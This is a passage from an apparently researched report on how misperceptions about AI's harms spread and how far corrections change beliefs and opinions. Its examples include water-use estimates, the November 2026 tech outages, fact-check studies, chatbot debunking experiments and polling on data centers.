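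The claim about a bottle of water per email spread in the second way, so a reader who saw it in five places had seen only Ren's one estimate. Availability in the strict sense concerns how often something happens, so it doesn't explain a claim about an amount. But anyone who has heard only one figure for AI's water use will give that figure when asked. The pressure to keep quiet is harder to demonstrate. A resident at a meeting about a data center might doubt the bottle claim and decide not to say so, but polls don't record such decisions.

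True beliefs can also spread by cascade. Warnings about smoking reached most people through repetition and social pressure. To find out whether a belief is false, someone has to trace it back to its source, as Masley did with the bottle claim.

### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026, a run of computer failures gave Americans new examples to draw on. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, lists the main ones. Microsoft's email and office services failed on November 11. Two days later, a fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights across the country for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had payment problems on November 16, and Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had outages the next day.

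People explained the outages with ideas they already had in mind. In Sullivan's *Could everything be broken?* (2026), Chuck Amasio, a 68-year-old stranded at Newark airport, said his first thought was of wars in which an enemy shuts down airspace or a power grid. Officials said a technology upgrade had overloaded old equipment. *Tech Troubles*, a Rasmussen Reports poll of 1,050 likely voters, found that 46% believed the outages were part of a coordinated cyberattack, while 28% thought they were a coincidence. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of an attack or of any link between the failures.

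Others blamed AI. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) called it the "chief suspect". *Conspiracy Cranks Are Having an Absolute Field Day* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Facebook video with more than 57,000 likes that listed an "AI takeover" among the possible causes of a global blackout predicted for November 17. In *The Airports Went Dark*, the blogger Coleman (2026) reviewed the Microsoft and airport failures and several from the summer. He concluded that they formed a pattern and that AI was behind part of it, but admitted that he couldn't prove it. His list leaves out ordinary weeks, so readers can't judge from it how often this many systems fail by chance.

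Chance produces clusters more often than people expect. If serious outages happened independently, at an average of one a week, five or more would fall in the same week about once every five years. People rarely remember the weeks without any. The true rate of such failures is unknown, so this calculation can't rule out a common cause for November's outages, but it does show that a cluster alone is weak evidence of one.

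Newspapers may also have reported small failures that they would have ignored in October. Lichtenstein and colleagues reprinted a 1970s news item about the same problem, in which the National Earthquake Information Center said a few earthquakes in populated areas may have misled the public into thinking earthquakes had become unusually frequent. YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026) reported a similar belief about outages in late November 2026. Those Americans may well have been right, since a record-breaking halt to flights had occurred only a week or so earlier, but they could not have known it from the number of outages they remembered.

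AI did have something to do with at least one of the failures. AI tools had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, and organizations hurried to install the repairs. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said this patching was why some NSA systems did not come back up. Mathis cites a report in which experts blamed most of the failures on repairs of this kind. That explanation fits Microsoft's outage badly, because the company traced it to a defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, before the PHP alert, and said AI had not caused it. There is no evidence that AI broke into these systems or shut them down, but the belief that AI-discovered flaws led to a rushed repair at the NSA matches the official account.

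The number of people who blamed AI is unknown because Rasmussen asked about a cyberattack, not AI. Online posts are also a poor guide. Suspected bot accounts produced nearly a third of the conspiratorial posts, according to *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* (Sabin, 2026), so people reading them would have seen what looked like more believers than there were.

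### Harms that leave few examples

People who judge by examples will tend to miss harms that don't produce any, such as gradual ones. The 5.3% fall in call center jobs was spread over almost three years, while the FAA stopped every flight on a single day. A worker whose contract lapsed may not know whether a chatbot had anything to do with it, so even the people affected may have no story to tell.

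Other harms are visible only in statistics. Suppose a bank's AI system rejects 12% of qualified applicants from one ethnic group and 9% from another. Each rejected applicant gets an ordinary rejection letter, and only someone with all the records can see the difference. This may help explain why AI researchers in the German survey rated it far more likely than the public did that AI would favor certain groups of people. AI also gets less credit than it should for preventing injuries. If a Waymo taxi avoids a crash that a human driver would have had, the people who would have been hurt don't know it, while anyone the taxi does injure may appear on the evening news.

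Future harms have no victims yet, but films and novels can supply imaginary ones, which may be why the German public rated loss of control over AI as more likely than the experts did. In Ward's experiment, the most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was the only story the team had invented and set in the future. The stories also differed in subject, so its success can't be attributed to the victim alone.

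People find it hard to relate to a future harm that has no vivid story attached. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by researchers at campaign and policy groups, attributes the weak response to extinction warnings partly to people avoiding thoughts of death and struggling to grasp exponential growth. It also argues that these warnings contain nothing people can connect with their own lives.

*The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two experiments in which people used AI to write a personalized simulation of a long-term risk. The simulation made the risk feel closer than a short scenario written by an expert did, by 0.36 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.38 in the other. Its effect on attitudes was less reliable. The same method could make an unlikely or exaggerated danger feel close just as easily as a serious one, because the feeling of closeness doesn't depend on how likely the danger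 is.

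## What corrections do to false beliefs, and why the beliefs last

A false claim that comes easily to mind can survive for years after journalists and officials refute it. In 2004, American investigators concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded in 2003, and the press reported this widely. Yet in a 2015 poll, 42% of Americans still believed that American troops had found such weapons, according to Nyhan's 2021 review, *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*.

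Suppose a newspaper corrects the claim that every chatbot reply uses a bottle of water. The correction will change what Maria thinks next year only if she sees it, accepts it, remembers it and uses it when she reasons about AI. Researchers have studied each of these steps, but almost always with claims about politics or health.

### Few people see corrections

Most corrections never reach the people who hold the false belief. In *Inattention and Differential Exposure*, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues measured this for the false claim that fraud was widespread in the 2020 American presidential election. They combined surveys with records of the web pages participants visited, and used a language model to sort articles about election fraud by whether they questioned the claim.

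Accurate information was easy to find. About 85% of visits to articles about election fraud in 2020 were to articles that questioned claims of fraud. But 45% of Joe Biden's supporters and 56% of Donald Trump's opened no article about fraud, and only 9% of Biden's supporters and 4% of Trump's opened a fact-check.

Trump's supporters were also more likely to see the claim again. In the week after they opened an article that questioned it, 34% of the time they opened another that repeated it without question, compared with 17% for Biden's supporters. These records leave out television and the text of social media posts, so people probably saw more corrections and more false claims than were recorded.

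Other claims show a similar mismatch. Nyhan cites research on Americans who read articles from untrustworthy websites that fact-checkers had examined in the weeks before the 2016 election. Only 3% of them also read the fact-check.

A fact-check usually appears once, while politicians and friendly media can repeat a useful claim for years. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the share had fallen back to its earlier level. No politician is known to promote the bottle claim, but news outlets have kept repeating it even after Ren, who made the estimate, stopped defending it.

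### Corrections rarely backfire

For about a decade, many journalists thought false beliefs lasted because corrections made people believe them more strongly. The idea came from *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010), which reported experiments with students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest.

In a 2005 experiment, 130 students read a mock news article in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war and spoke of a risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. For a randomly chosen group, the article added that an official report had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. All the students then said whether they agreed that Iraq had possessed such weapons and had hidden or destroyed them just before the invasion. A second experiment, in 2006, corrected Bush's claim that his tax cuts had increased government revenue.

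| Share agreeing with the false claim | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq had WMD, conservatives | 32% | 64% |
| Iraq had WMD, everyone else | 22% | 13% |
| Tax cuts raised revenue, conservatives | 36% | 67% |
| Tax cuts raised revenue, everyone else | 31% | 28% |

Nyhan and Reifler called the increase among conservatives a backfire effect. They suggested that people who dislike a correction think up arguments against it, and can end up with more reasons for their belief than before. They did not record what the students were thinking, so this explanation remained a guess. Distrust of the press alone would not explain the increase, because a reader who distrusts a newspaper should ignore its correction and hold the belief as strongly as before.

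The evidence was thin even then, because only 33 students in the Iraq experiment were conservatives, and about five of them answering differently would account for the doubling. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the experiment in 2006 with simpler wording, the correction made conservatives more accurate. They also corrected the claim, popular with liberals, that Bush had banned stem cell research, when he had only limited federal funding for it. That correction persuaded moderates and conservatives but made no measurable difference to liberals. Two of the five experiments that Nyhan counts showed a backfire.

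Journalists turned this into a general rule. Nyhan quotes ABC News telling its audience that people ignore facts that contradict their beliefs or twist them to fit.

Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested for the backfire effect on a much larger scale, with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, including the polarized ones where it seemed most likely. They found no correction that triggered it. According to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections moved beliefs significantly toward the facts on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. An earlier version of the research, which Poynter (2016) described, covered 36 issues and found one backfire, on the Iraq claim, but it disappeared when the researchers simplified the wording. *The limitations of the backfire effect* (2017) repeated a later experiment by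 Nyhan and Reifler on flu vaccines and found no backfire either.

Some psychologists worried about another kind of backfire, in which a correction might repeat a false claim and so make it familiar to people who had never heard it. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* tested this with unfamiliar claims and a week's delay between reading and testing. Across three experiments, people who read a correction did not end up with stronger misconceptions than people who had read nothing. A newspaper can therefore probably repeat the bottle figure to correct it without doing harm.

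Nyhan concluded in 2021 that backfire effects are "extremely rare in practice" and cannot explain why false beliefs last. Corrections usually make people somewhat more accurate, even people with a motive to resist them. In a January 2021 experiment by Lavigne and colleagues, a fact-check of Trump's fraud claims lowered belief in them by 0.20 points on a four-point scale and made Trump's supporters more accurate too.

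Some corrections barely change beliefs, however. Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, showed 3,000 people in Brazil, India and Britain real Facebook posts about COVID-19. Under four of the false posts, some participants saw a short comment from another user saying that the post was wrong. The comments lowered belief by 0.01 to 0.16 points on a four-point scale, and most of these changes could have been chance. Adding a link to a news organization's fact-check made no clear difference. British participants hardly believed the posts to begin with, which left little to correct. Still, the results give little reason to hope that a one-line reply under a viral post about AI's water use would change many minds.

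Corrections can also make people doubt things that are true. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* compared several ways of fighting misinformation in the United States and Poland. One lowered Americans' belief in false statements by 0.27 points, but also lowered their belief in true statements by 0.13. A reader who learns that the bottle figure is wrong might start to doubt accurate reports of data centers straining wells in dry towns.

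### How quickly the gains fade

People who accept a correction may still forget it. Porter and Wood tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain in the autumn of 2020 (*The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, 2021). The fact-checks lowered belief in the false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, while reading a false claim without a correction raised belief in it by less than 0.07. Most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later, though they may have shrunk considerably by then.

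Fact-checks about COVID-19 did worse over a longer period. In experiments in the United States and Britain during the pandemic, people read four fact-checks that refuted claims such as that antibiotics cure the disease. Right afterwards, they believed the claims less than people who had read about something else, by 30% in the United States and 45% in Britain. By the next survey, roughly five weeks later in the United States and eight in Britain, the researchers could no longer detect a difference. Some participants read the same fact-checks a second time, and their accuracy improved again, by about as much as if they had never seen them before. Heavy news coverage of the pandemic may have weakened the corrections' effect, so false beliefs about a subject with less coverage might return more slowly.

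Carey, Chun and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Reach of Targeted Corrections*, found a rate of decline between these two. In December 2022 they showed Americans a fact-check of a claim, made by the losing candidate's side in the election for governor of Arizona, that voting equipment had failed only in conservative areas. The fact-check lowered belief in the claim by 0.27 points on a four-point scale. About six weeks later the effect was 0.11 points, roughly 40% of its original size.

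A belief that loses 60% of a correction's effect in six weeks loses about 14% of what remains each week, since 0.86 multiplied by itself six times is about 0.40. Suppose that Maria is 80% sure that a chatbot reply uses a bottle of water, and that a correction cuts this by half, to 40%. Her gain is 40 points. If she never hears the claim again, the gain shrinks each week to 0.86 of its size. Now suppose that she also sees the claim repeated every week, and that each repetition costs her two more points:

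gain next week = 0.86 × gain this week − 2, or zero if that is negative

| Weeks after the correction | Maria's certainty, claim never repeated | Maria's certainty, claim repeated weekly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 54% |
| 4 | 58% | 65% |
| 6 | 64% | 72% |
| 10 | 71% | 80% |

She believed the correction, but its effect faded gradually, and after ten weeks of repetition she is back where she started. A pollster who asked her only before the correction and ten weeks after it would wrongly conclude that it had failed, or that she had refused to believe it. A second correction in the sixth week, if it worked as well as the first, would cut her certainty from 72% to 36%, after which it would start rising again.

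The weekly loss of 14% comes from a single claim about an election, and the two points for each repetition are invented. A real belief might also fade quickly at first and then level off. But even if these rates are wrong, forgetting and repetition both work against a correction that appears only once.

### Reasoning from a claim after rejecting it

People can also remember a correction and still reason as if the claim were true. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, and they often study it with a story about a warehouse fire. Participants read a series of short reports. Early on, they read that there were cans of paint and gas cylinders in a closet near where the fire began, and later that the closet was in fact empty. They then answer questions such as why there was so much smoke. Many still mention the paint and gas, including some who correctly recall, when asked directly,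 that the closet was empty.

People probably keep relying on the retracted detail because the retraction leaves the fire unexplained, and the paint and gas are the only cause they remember. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, whose 1994 experiments made the task well known, found that people relied on the paint and gas much less when a later report offered another cause, such as signs of arson. Nyhan and Reifler later tested the idea with a political event and found that an alternative explanation worked better than a denial, even one with unusually strong evidence.

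Some claims about AI have the same structure as the warehouse story. Someone who blamed AI for the failure of Microsoft's email service in November 2026, and then read only that AI was not responsible, would still not have known the cause. Microsoft's account fills that gap by attributing the failure to a defect in a network fix. Claims about layoffs are harder to correct, because a company that withdraws its claim that AI replaced its workers may not say why it laid them off.

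The bottle claim is about an amount rather than an event, so the closest equivalent to an alternative explanation is a more accurate number. Telling Maria "a few milliliters" gives her a figure to recall when the subject comes up, whereas if she hears "much less than a bottle," the bottle is still the only quantity she can recall. Explaining how the mistake arose might also help, although the warehouse experiments didn't test that.

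### A correction seldom spreads to related beliefs

Carey and colleagues designed their Arizona experiment mainly to test whether correcting one claim changes the wider belief behind it. In the experiment, 2,896 Americans read either the fact-check or an article about birdwatching, then answered questions about the Arizona election and about American elections in general.

The fact-check clearly reduced belief in the claim about the voting equipment, which it addressed directly. It had a much smaller effect, 0.06 points on a four-point scale, on the belief that Democrat Katie Hobbs won because of fraud. It had no measurable effect on confidence in the national vote counts of 2022 or 2020, or on how many seats in Congress people thought fraud had decided.

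Part of the explanation could be that many people had no room to improve. About half of the participants already had complete confidence in the national counts, and more than 60% thought fraud had decided no seats. But Carey and colleagues found no sign that the fact-check had a larger effect on people who began with doubts.

The result doesn't show that people are irrational, because a person who believes in widespread fraud usually has many reasons for it, and the fact-check removed one. Learning that voting equipment failed in liberal areas as well as conservative ones gives them little evidence about whether somebody cheated in Georgia two years earlier. Similarly, Maria could accept that a reply uses a few milliliters of water and still believe that AI harms the environment, because she has also read about power plants and noise. Whether such corrections change what people want governments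 to do is a separate question.

Corrections about vaccines had a similarly narrow effect. In *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries* (Porter, Velez and Wood, 2023), corrections reduced belief in the false claims they targeted but, as Carey and colleagues note, did not make participants more willing to get vaccinated. In the experiment by Altay and colleagues, the comments did not significantly change belief in the posts that nobody had corrected.

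When a correction does affect other beliefs, it may affect the wrong ones. One of the pandemic fact-checks refuted the claim that the Chinese government had created the coronavirus as a weapon. Americans who read it also believed less strongly, by 0.31 points on a four-point scale, that the virus had escaped from a Chinese laboratory and that the government was covering this up. The fact-check had not addressed that claim, which the researchers first classed as false but experts later came to regard as unresolved. Readers apparently treated the two claims as one because both blamed the Chinese government. Similarly, someone who learns that a chatbot reply uses little water might conclude that a proposed data center will too.

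### Corrections from chatbots, and warnings in advance

Conversations with AI systems have produced some of the longest-lasting corrections. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported an experiment in which about 2,200 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Some then discussed the theory for three rounds with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to rebut the evidence they had given. Others talked with the model about something unrelated. Among those who discussed the theory, belief in it fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later.

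This is a much better record than the pandemic fact-checks had. A chatbot can respond to the reason a person gives, whereas a journalist writing an article has to guess what readers' reasons are. Participants also spent several minutes thinking about the evidence, which may have helped them remember it.

*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) found smaller effects that faded sooner than those in the earlier work. It tested prebunking, which means refuting a false claim before people meet it in full. The idea comes from vaccines, in which a weakened dose prepares the body for the real infection. In the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election, 5,432 registered American voters either talked with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o or read an article the model had written. Some voters got material refuting rumors about non-citizens voting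 or dead people on the voter rolls, and the rest got material on a neutral subject, such as making a plan to vote.

Everyone then read two published articles that promoted the rumors and rated their agreement with the rumors from 0 to 10. Agreement, which had averaged 4.7 at the start, rose by 0.19 points among people given the neutral material and fell by 0.13 among those given the warning, a difference of 0.32. About a week later, after the election, the difference was 0.20. The warning also raised confidence in the national vote count by 0.16 points, but after the election that gain was too small to distinguish from zero. By then, voters' confidence depended far more on whether their candidate had won.

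The 20% reduction that Costello and colleagues found would be well over one point on the same scale, several times the effect that Linegar and colleagues found. Differences between the experiments could explain the gap. Costello and colleagues recruited people who already believed a theory, so belief had more room to fall, while many of the voters in Linegar's experiment doubted the rumors from the beginning. Linegar and colleagues also kept their chatbot to a script, and their voters read articles promoting the rumors immediately after the warning.

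Articles reduced belief in the rumors about as much as chatbots did, so the information may matter more than the conversation. Articles are also cheaper and easier to check. However, only 624 people read the articles, compared with 4,808 who used the chatbot, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for either.

Unlike the effect of the Arizona fact-check, the effect of the warnings spread to related claims. People warned about rumors of non-citizens voting also became more skeptical of rumors about dead voters, and vice versa. Belief in the rumors that a warning didn't address fell by 0.48 points immediately and 0.44 a week later, more than belief in the rumors it did address. This may be because everyone had just read articles promoting the rumors on their own topic and nothing promoting the others. The two topics were also closely related, since both concern ineligible people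 on the voter rolls, whereas Carey and colleagues looked for a change in confidence in whole elections.

### Claims about AI

None of these experiments corrected a claim about a harm of AI. They covered wars, taxes, elections, diseases and conspiracy theories, and any that involved AI used it to deliver the correction. People usually accept a correction at least in part, but much of the gain is gone within weeks. These findings are the most likely to apply to claims about AI harms because they recur across subjects and countries. How much a correction helps and how quickly its effect fades vary too much between claims to predict either for the bottle figure.

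Most of the stubborn beliefs in these experiments help a political party or its leader. Fewer people have that kind of stake in how much water a chatbot uses, which should make false claims about it easier to correct. But the accurate figure is harder to state simply than "no weapons". Current estimates run from 0.26 to 29 milliliters a reply, or from a few drops to two tablespoons. An honest correction has to give that range, which may be harder to remember than "a bottle of water".

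Distrust of the source can also make a correction less persuasive. In the election and conspiracy experiments, the chatbot's developer had no obvious stake in the answer. But when a chatbot tells Maria how little water chatbots use, the claim benefits the industry that built it, which she may already distrust. A fact-check from a water utility or a university would avoid this problem, but Maria would first have to come across it.

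## Whether corrected facts change opinions of AI and data centers

Corrections usually make people's beliefs more accurate for at least a few weeks, but often don't change their opinions. Most of the evidence comes from studies of immigration and election candidates. Researchers have run only a few experiments on AI, and most of those did not correct a false belief.

Americans tend to overestimate how many immigrants live in the country. According to one theory, people like a minority group less the larger they think it is, so learning the lower, accurate figure should improve their attitudes. Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019), in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, tested this in seven survey experiments over 11 years. People who saw accurate figures lowered their estimates, but their attitudes toward immigration hardly changed, even when the researchers explicitly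 corrected their mistakes.

In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues (2020) showed people fact-checks of claims from Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, including one about rising crime. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, including those of Trump's supporters, but did not change how favorably people viewed him.

In some studies, though, information did change opinions. Students became more supportive of welfare spending after Kuklinski and colleagues told them its real share of the federal budget. Haaland and Roth (2020) found that Americans supported immigration more after reading research evidence that it had not hurt local workers. In both cases the information concerned a reason people commonly give for their opinion, either public money or jobs. The number of immigrants, by contrast, may not be a reason for many people's opinions.

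### Why opinions stay the same

Hopkins and colleagues suggest that people's attitudes may cause their mistaken beliefs. If people feel uneasy about immigration and have never seen a figure for the immigrant population, they guess a high one, and learning the true figure doesn't remove their unease. The affect heuristic implies the same for AI. If Maria accepted the bottle claim because she dislikes AI, a better figure would correct the claim, but she would still dislike AI.

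Another explanation is that the corrected fact was never an important reason for the person's opinion. The *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, surveyed more than 3,200 American adults in June 2026. Nearly 80% of both supporters and opponents of a local data center said they considered all five listed factors: residents' quality of life, the local economy, AI development, the environment and local resources. People easily agree to every item on a list, so this probably overstates how many reasons they have. But a person with even three reasons can drop one and still oppose the data center.

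People may also change their reasons to protect an opinion they want to keep. *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?* reports an experiment that tested for this with 962 Americans in January 2022. All participants learned that 8.6% of white Americans received food stamps, then guessed the share among Mexican immigrants. A randomly chosen group then learned the true share, about 15%. Those who had guessed too high lowered their estimates, but their support for immigration and for food stamp funding did not detectably change.

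The researchers found no sign that people kept their opinions by replacing an economic objection with a cultural one. They also asked what share of Mexican immigrants *should* be allowed to receive food stamps, since someone who learns that fewer immigrants use welfare than they thought could keep their opinion by deciding that even this number is too many. Among everyone who had guessed too high, the correction lowered the acceptable share by 2.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.23). Among those who had guessed more than 11.4 points too high, it fell from about 43% to 34% (p = 0.004).

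The researchers had not planned to analyze that second group separately, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions from it. The drop could also have happened without defensiveness. Someone who thinks 45% of a group receives food stamps, and that most of them need the help, will probably say about 45% should be eligible. If she learns the real figure is 15%, she may lower her answer about eligibility too. People also learned from the correction that Mexican immigrants used food stamps at nearly twice the rate of white people, which confirmed the difference for anyone who objected to it.

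The same ambiguity would arise with AI. Suppose Maria learns that a chatbot reply uses a few milliliters of water and says that even a few are too many. She may be looking for a reason to keep her opinion, or she may always have thought that chatbots aren't worth any water.

### The size of a correction and the weight of a belief

A simple formula shows why a successful correction can leave an opinion almost unchanged:

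change in opinion = change in belief × weight of that belief

A belief's weight in an opinion is how far the opinion moves when the belief moves by one point. Suppose Maria, Ray and Ana each rate their opposition to a proposed data center at 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. Each also rates how badly it would strain the town's water, then reads an accurate report that puts the strain at 3.

| Person | Water strain, before → after | Weight | Opposition, before → after |
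|---|---|---|---|
| Maria, who also objects to the noise, the power lines and AI itself | 9 → 3 | 0.1 | 8 → 7.4 |
| Ray, who worries mainly about his well | 9 → 3 | 0.6 | 8 → 4.4 |
| Ana, who also cares mainly about water but was nearly right | 4 → 3 | 0.6 | 8 → 7.4 |

Maria and Ana change their opinions by the same amount, Maria because she learned a lot about something that matters little to her, and Ana because she learned little about something that matters a lot to her. An experiment that measured only their opposition would not show this difference. If the correction's effect faded as quickly as in the Arizona experiment, Ray's 3.6-point change would shrink to about 1.4 points after six weeks.

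The formula also shows why an average can mislead. In a town with nine people like Maria for every one like Ray, the average change is 0.9 points, even though a tenth of the residents have changed their minds substantially.

### A reported gain of 31 points

The Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026) reports the most optimistic result on data centers. The Rainey Center, a policy organization that favors building them, polled 1,010 registered voters in May 2026 and found that 29% viewed data centers favorably and 48% unfavorably. It then told them that modern data centers recycle water much as car washes do, that many reuse the same water for up to ten years, and that some newer cooling systems need very little. Asked whether this changed their view, 37% said it made them more supportive and 6% said less. The Rainey Center subtracted the second figure from the first and reported that support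 "swings by a net +31 points".

The 31-point figure is not a 31-point rise in support because it does not measure how far anyone moved. A voter who went from strongly to somewhat opposed would count as a gain. If all 29% who viewed data centers favorably answered "more supportive" just to express the view they already held, the message persuaded only 8% of voters. The true share is unknown because the poll had no comparison group and did not ask its favorability question again after the message.

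Masley at first cited the result as evidence that voters stop worrying once they learn the facts about water. After a reader pointed out how the center had calculated it, he called the framing deceptive and retracted the point.

Other questions in the poll had the same weakness, and some did not concern facts at all. The prospect of upgrades to the local power grid produced a net score of 33, higher than the water message that the center called its strongest result, but that question asked voters to react to a better deal. A survey in *People against data centers are really opposed to a 'bad bargain'* (Fernandez, 2026) did the same, and three-quarters of respondents said they would be more supportive if developers offset their costs. In the Virginia survey, the median person who did not support a local data center said they would do so for a one-time tax rebate of $10,000, while 22% would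 accept only payments above $1 million. These answers are hypothetical, but they suggest that many people would respond to better terms, whatever they believe about water.

### Whether the messages were true

A persuasive message is a correction only if it is accurate, and Rainey's messages were only partly accurate. Some data centers cool their servers with sealed loops that hold the same water for years. Others evaporate it, and the industry consumed an estimated 17 billion gallons in 2023, triple the 2014 figure, according to a May 2026 article in Fortune (2026). A month after the poll, companies including Amazon and Google were still announcing plans to cut water use sharply, according to another article in Fortune (2026). The message about water also left out the water that power plants use, which sealed loops in data centers do not reduce. A voter who concluded from it that data centers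 use almost no water would have replaced one misperception with another.

The statements about electricity were worse. One question asked whether "knowing that tech companies are required to build their own power" changed people's views. Two questions later, the poll described this commitment, the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, as voluntary and not legally enforceable. The companies that signed the pledge in March 2026 promised to cover the full cost of the new power generation they need, which is different from building their own plants.

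The center's most effective argument opened with a warning of "a lot of lies" about data centers, followed by the claim that new ones bring their own power instead of drawing from the grid. That claim is false as a general statement. Clark, Halsey and Alvarez (2026), in *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans*, report that only some operators generate electricity on site, and that the gas turbines they use are in short supply and tend to worsen local air quality.

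### Comparisons that made little difference

In *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, Clark and Halsey (2026) of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) did use random assignment. The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,247 registered voters for them in December 2025 to test whether people object to data centers' water use because they don't know how much water other things use.

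Every participant read that a Microsoft data center in Iowa had used 11.5 million gallons of water and about 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity in July 2022 while training an AI model. One third of the participants read nothing more. Another third also read that the water would fill 17 Olympic swimming pools, or supply seven golf courses for a month. The remaining third also read that the electricity would supply 100,000 homes, or a new aluminum smelter, for a month. More than 60% of participants opposed a local data center, with little difference between the three groups.

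The experiment could have detected a large effect of the comparisons, but not a small one. With about 750 people in each group, a gap of five or six points could be due to chance.

The comparisons were not corrections. The survey did not measure what people believed beforehand, so it is unknown whether the figures contradicted their beliefs. The water comparisons may also have had opposite effects, since seven golf courses sound like a modest amount of water and 17 Olympic pools sound like a lot. The electricity comparisons probably made the number more alarming. Because all three groups saw the basic figures, the experiment cannot show how the figures themselves affected opinion.

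Those figures may have mattered more than the comparisons. More than a quarter of the Caltech participants were unsure, which leaves less than 15% in support. A month earlier, a Harvard and MIT poll, also using YouGov, found 40% in support of a data center in their area and 32% opposed (Axios, *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows*). In March 2026, when national opposition was rising, Clark and colleagues found that 32% supported a data center in their county. Reading about millions of gallons first may have lowered support in December, but the Caltech question also specified a "hyperscale" center used for AI, which could explain the gap just as well.

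### Messages that changed support for regulation

The best experiment on public views of AI's environmental effects found that one short text can change both beliefs and policy opinions, but by different amounts. For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) recruited 2,142 Americans through Prolific and published their hypotheses in advance. A control group read nothing. The others read either that AI could cut energy use and emissions from buildings, or that its electricity use could rival that of whole countries. Each text credited its figures to either a scientist or a news article.

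Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100. The table shows how the answers of people who read a message differed from the control group's.

| Outcome | Positive message | Negative message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 (could be chance) | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidizing AI-controlled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
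| Belief that AI will be good for humanity | +1.8 (could be chance) | −10.5 |
| Expected future use of chatbots | −0.6 (could be chance) | −9.3 |

The results for regulation fit the formula. Dividing the change in opinion by the change in belief gives a weight of about 0.2 for each message (5.4 ÷ 29.4 and 4.2 ÷ 20.5). For subsidies, the positive message gives a weight of 0.75, probably because it described the technology that the subsidy would pay for. These calculations assume that the messages changed opinions only through beliefs about the environment. However, hopes for humanity fell after the negative message, which suggests that the messages had other effects.

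According to the abstract, positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the paper reports that this effect missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The increase in support after negative messages is also borderline. Brodeur and colleagues predicted the direction in advance and used a one-sided test, which gave p = 0.027, while a two-sided test would give about 0.054. Support was already fairly high in the control group, at 41.7, which may have left less room for a negative message to raise it.

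It made almost no difference whether the figures came from a scientist or a journalist. Neither has an obvious stake in the answer, so this doesn't show whether people would discount the same figures from a technology company.

These texts were not corrections either, and the negative one may have created misperceptions. It gave a scenario in which adding AI to every Google search would use 29.2 terawatt-hours a year, as much electricity as Ireland uses. At about 9 billion searches a day, that is 8.9 watt-hours per search, or 37 times what Google measured in 2025 for a median Gemini prompt. The experiment shows that an alarming figure can make people slightly more favorable to regulation. It does not show that replacing it with a lower figure would make them less favorable, although the similar weights for the two messages make that plausible. Participants answered right after reading, so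 the experiment did not measure how long the effects lasted.

An experiment reported by AIhub (2026) found that messages about AI's environmental effects raised users' trust but tended not to change their intentions to use AI responsibly. Brodeur and colleagues, however, found a drop in how much people expected to use chatbots. People may say they will use something less without doing so, and neither result shows what they did afterwards.

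A trial by two economists could help show whether information about AI's environmental effects changes opinions of it. *Perceptions of AI and the Environment* (Abel and Kalra, 2026) describes a plan to recruit 1,400 Americans and divide them into three equal groups. One would read about local effects of AI such as water shortages, another would learn how much energy different AI tasks use, and a control group would get neither. The researchers planned to measure participants' attitudes, their intentions, and how much they used AI in a task during the experiment. They planned to finish by the end of May 2026, but the registry entry lists no results.

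The group that learns how much energy different tasks use would receive something close to a correction, but the trial may be too small to detect a change in opinion. Brodeur and colleagues found an effect on regulation of about a tenth of a standard deviation, judging from the p-value and the group sizes. An experiment with 467 people per group would miss an effect that small more often than not.

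### What opposition to data centers rests on

Whether facts about water or electricity could change many minds depends on why people oppose data centers, and researchers at the University of Virginia think these are not the main reasons. *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) describes their experiment, in which they asked 809 American adults how they would feel about a new data center, distribution warehouse, nuclear power plant or landfill within 10 miles of their home. Each person was asked about only one of the four, chosen at random.

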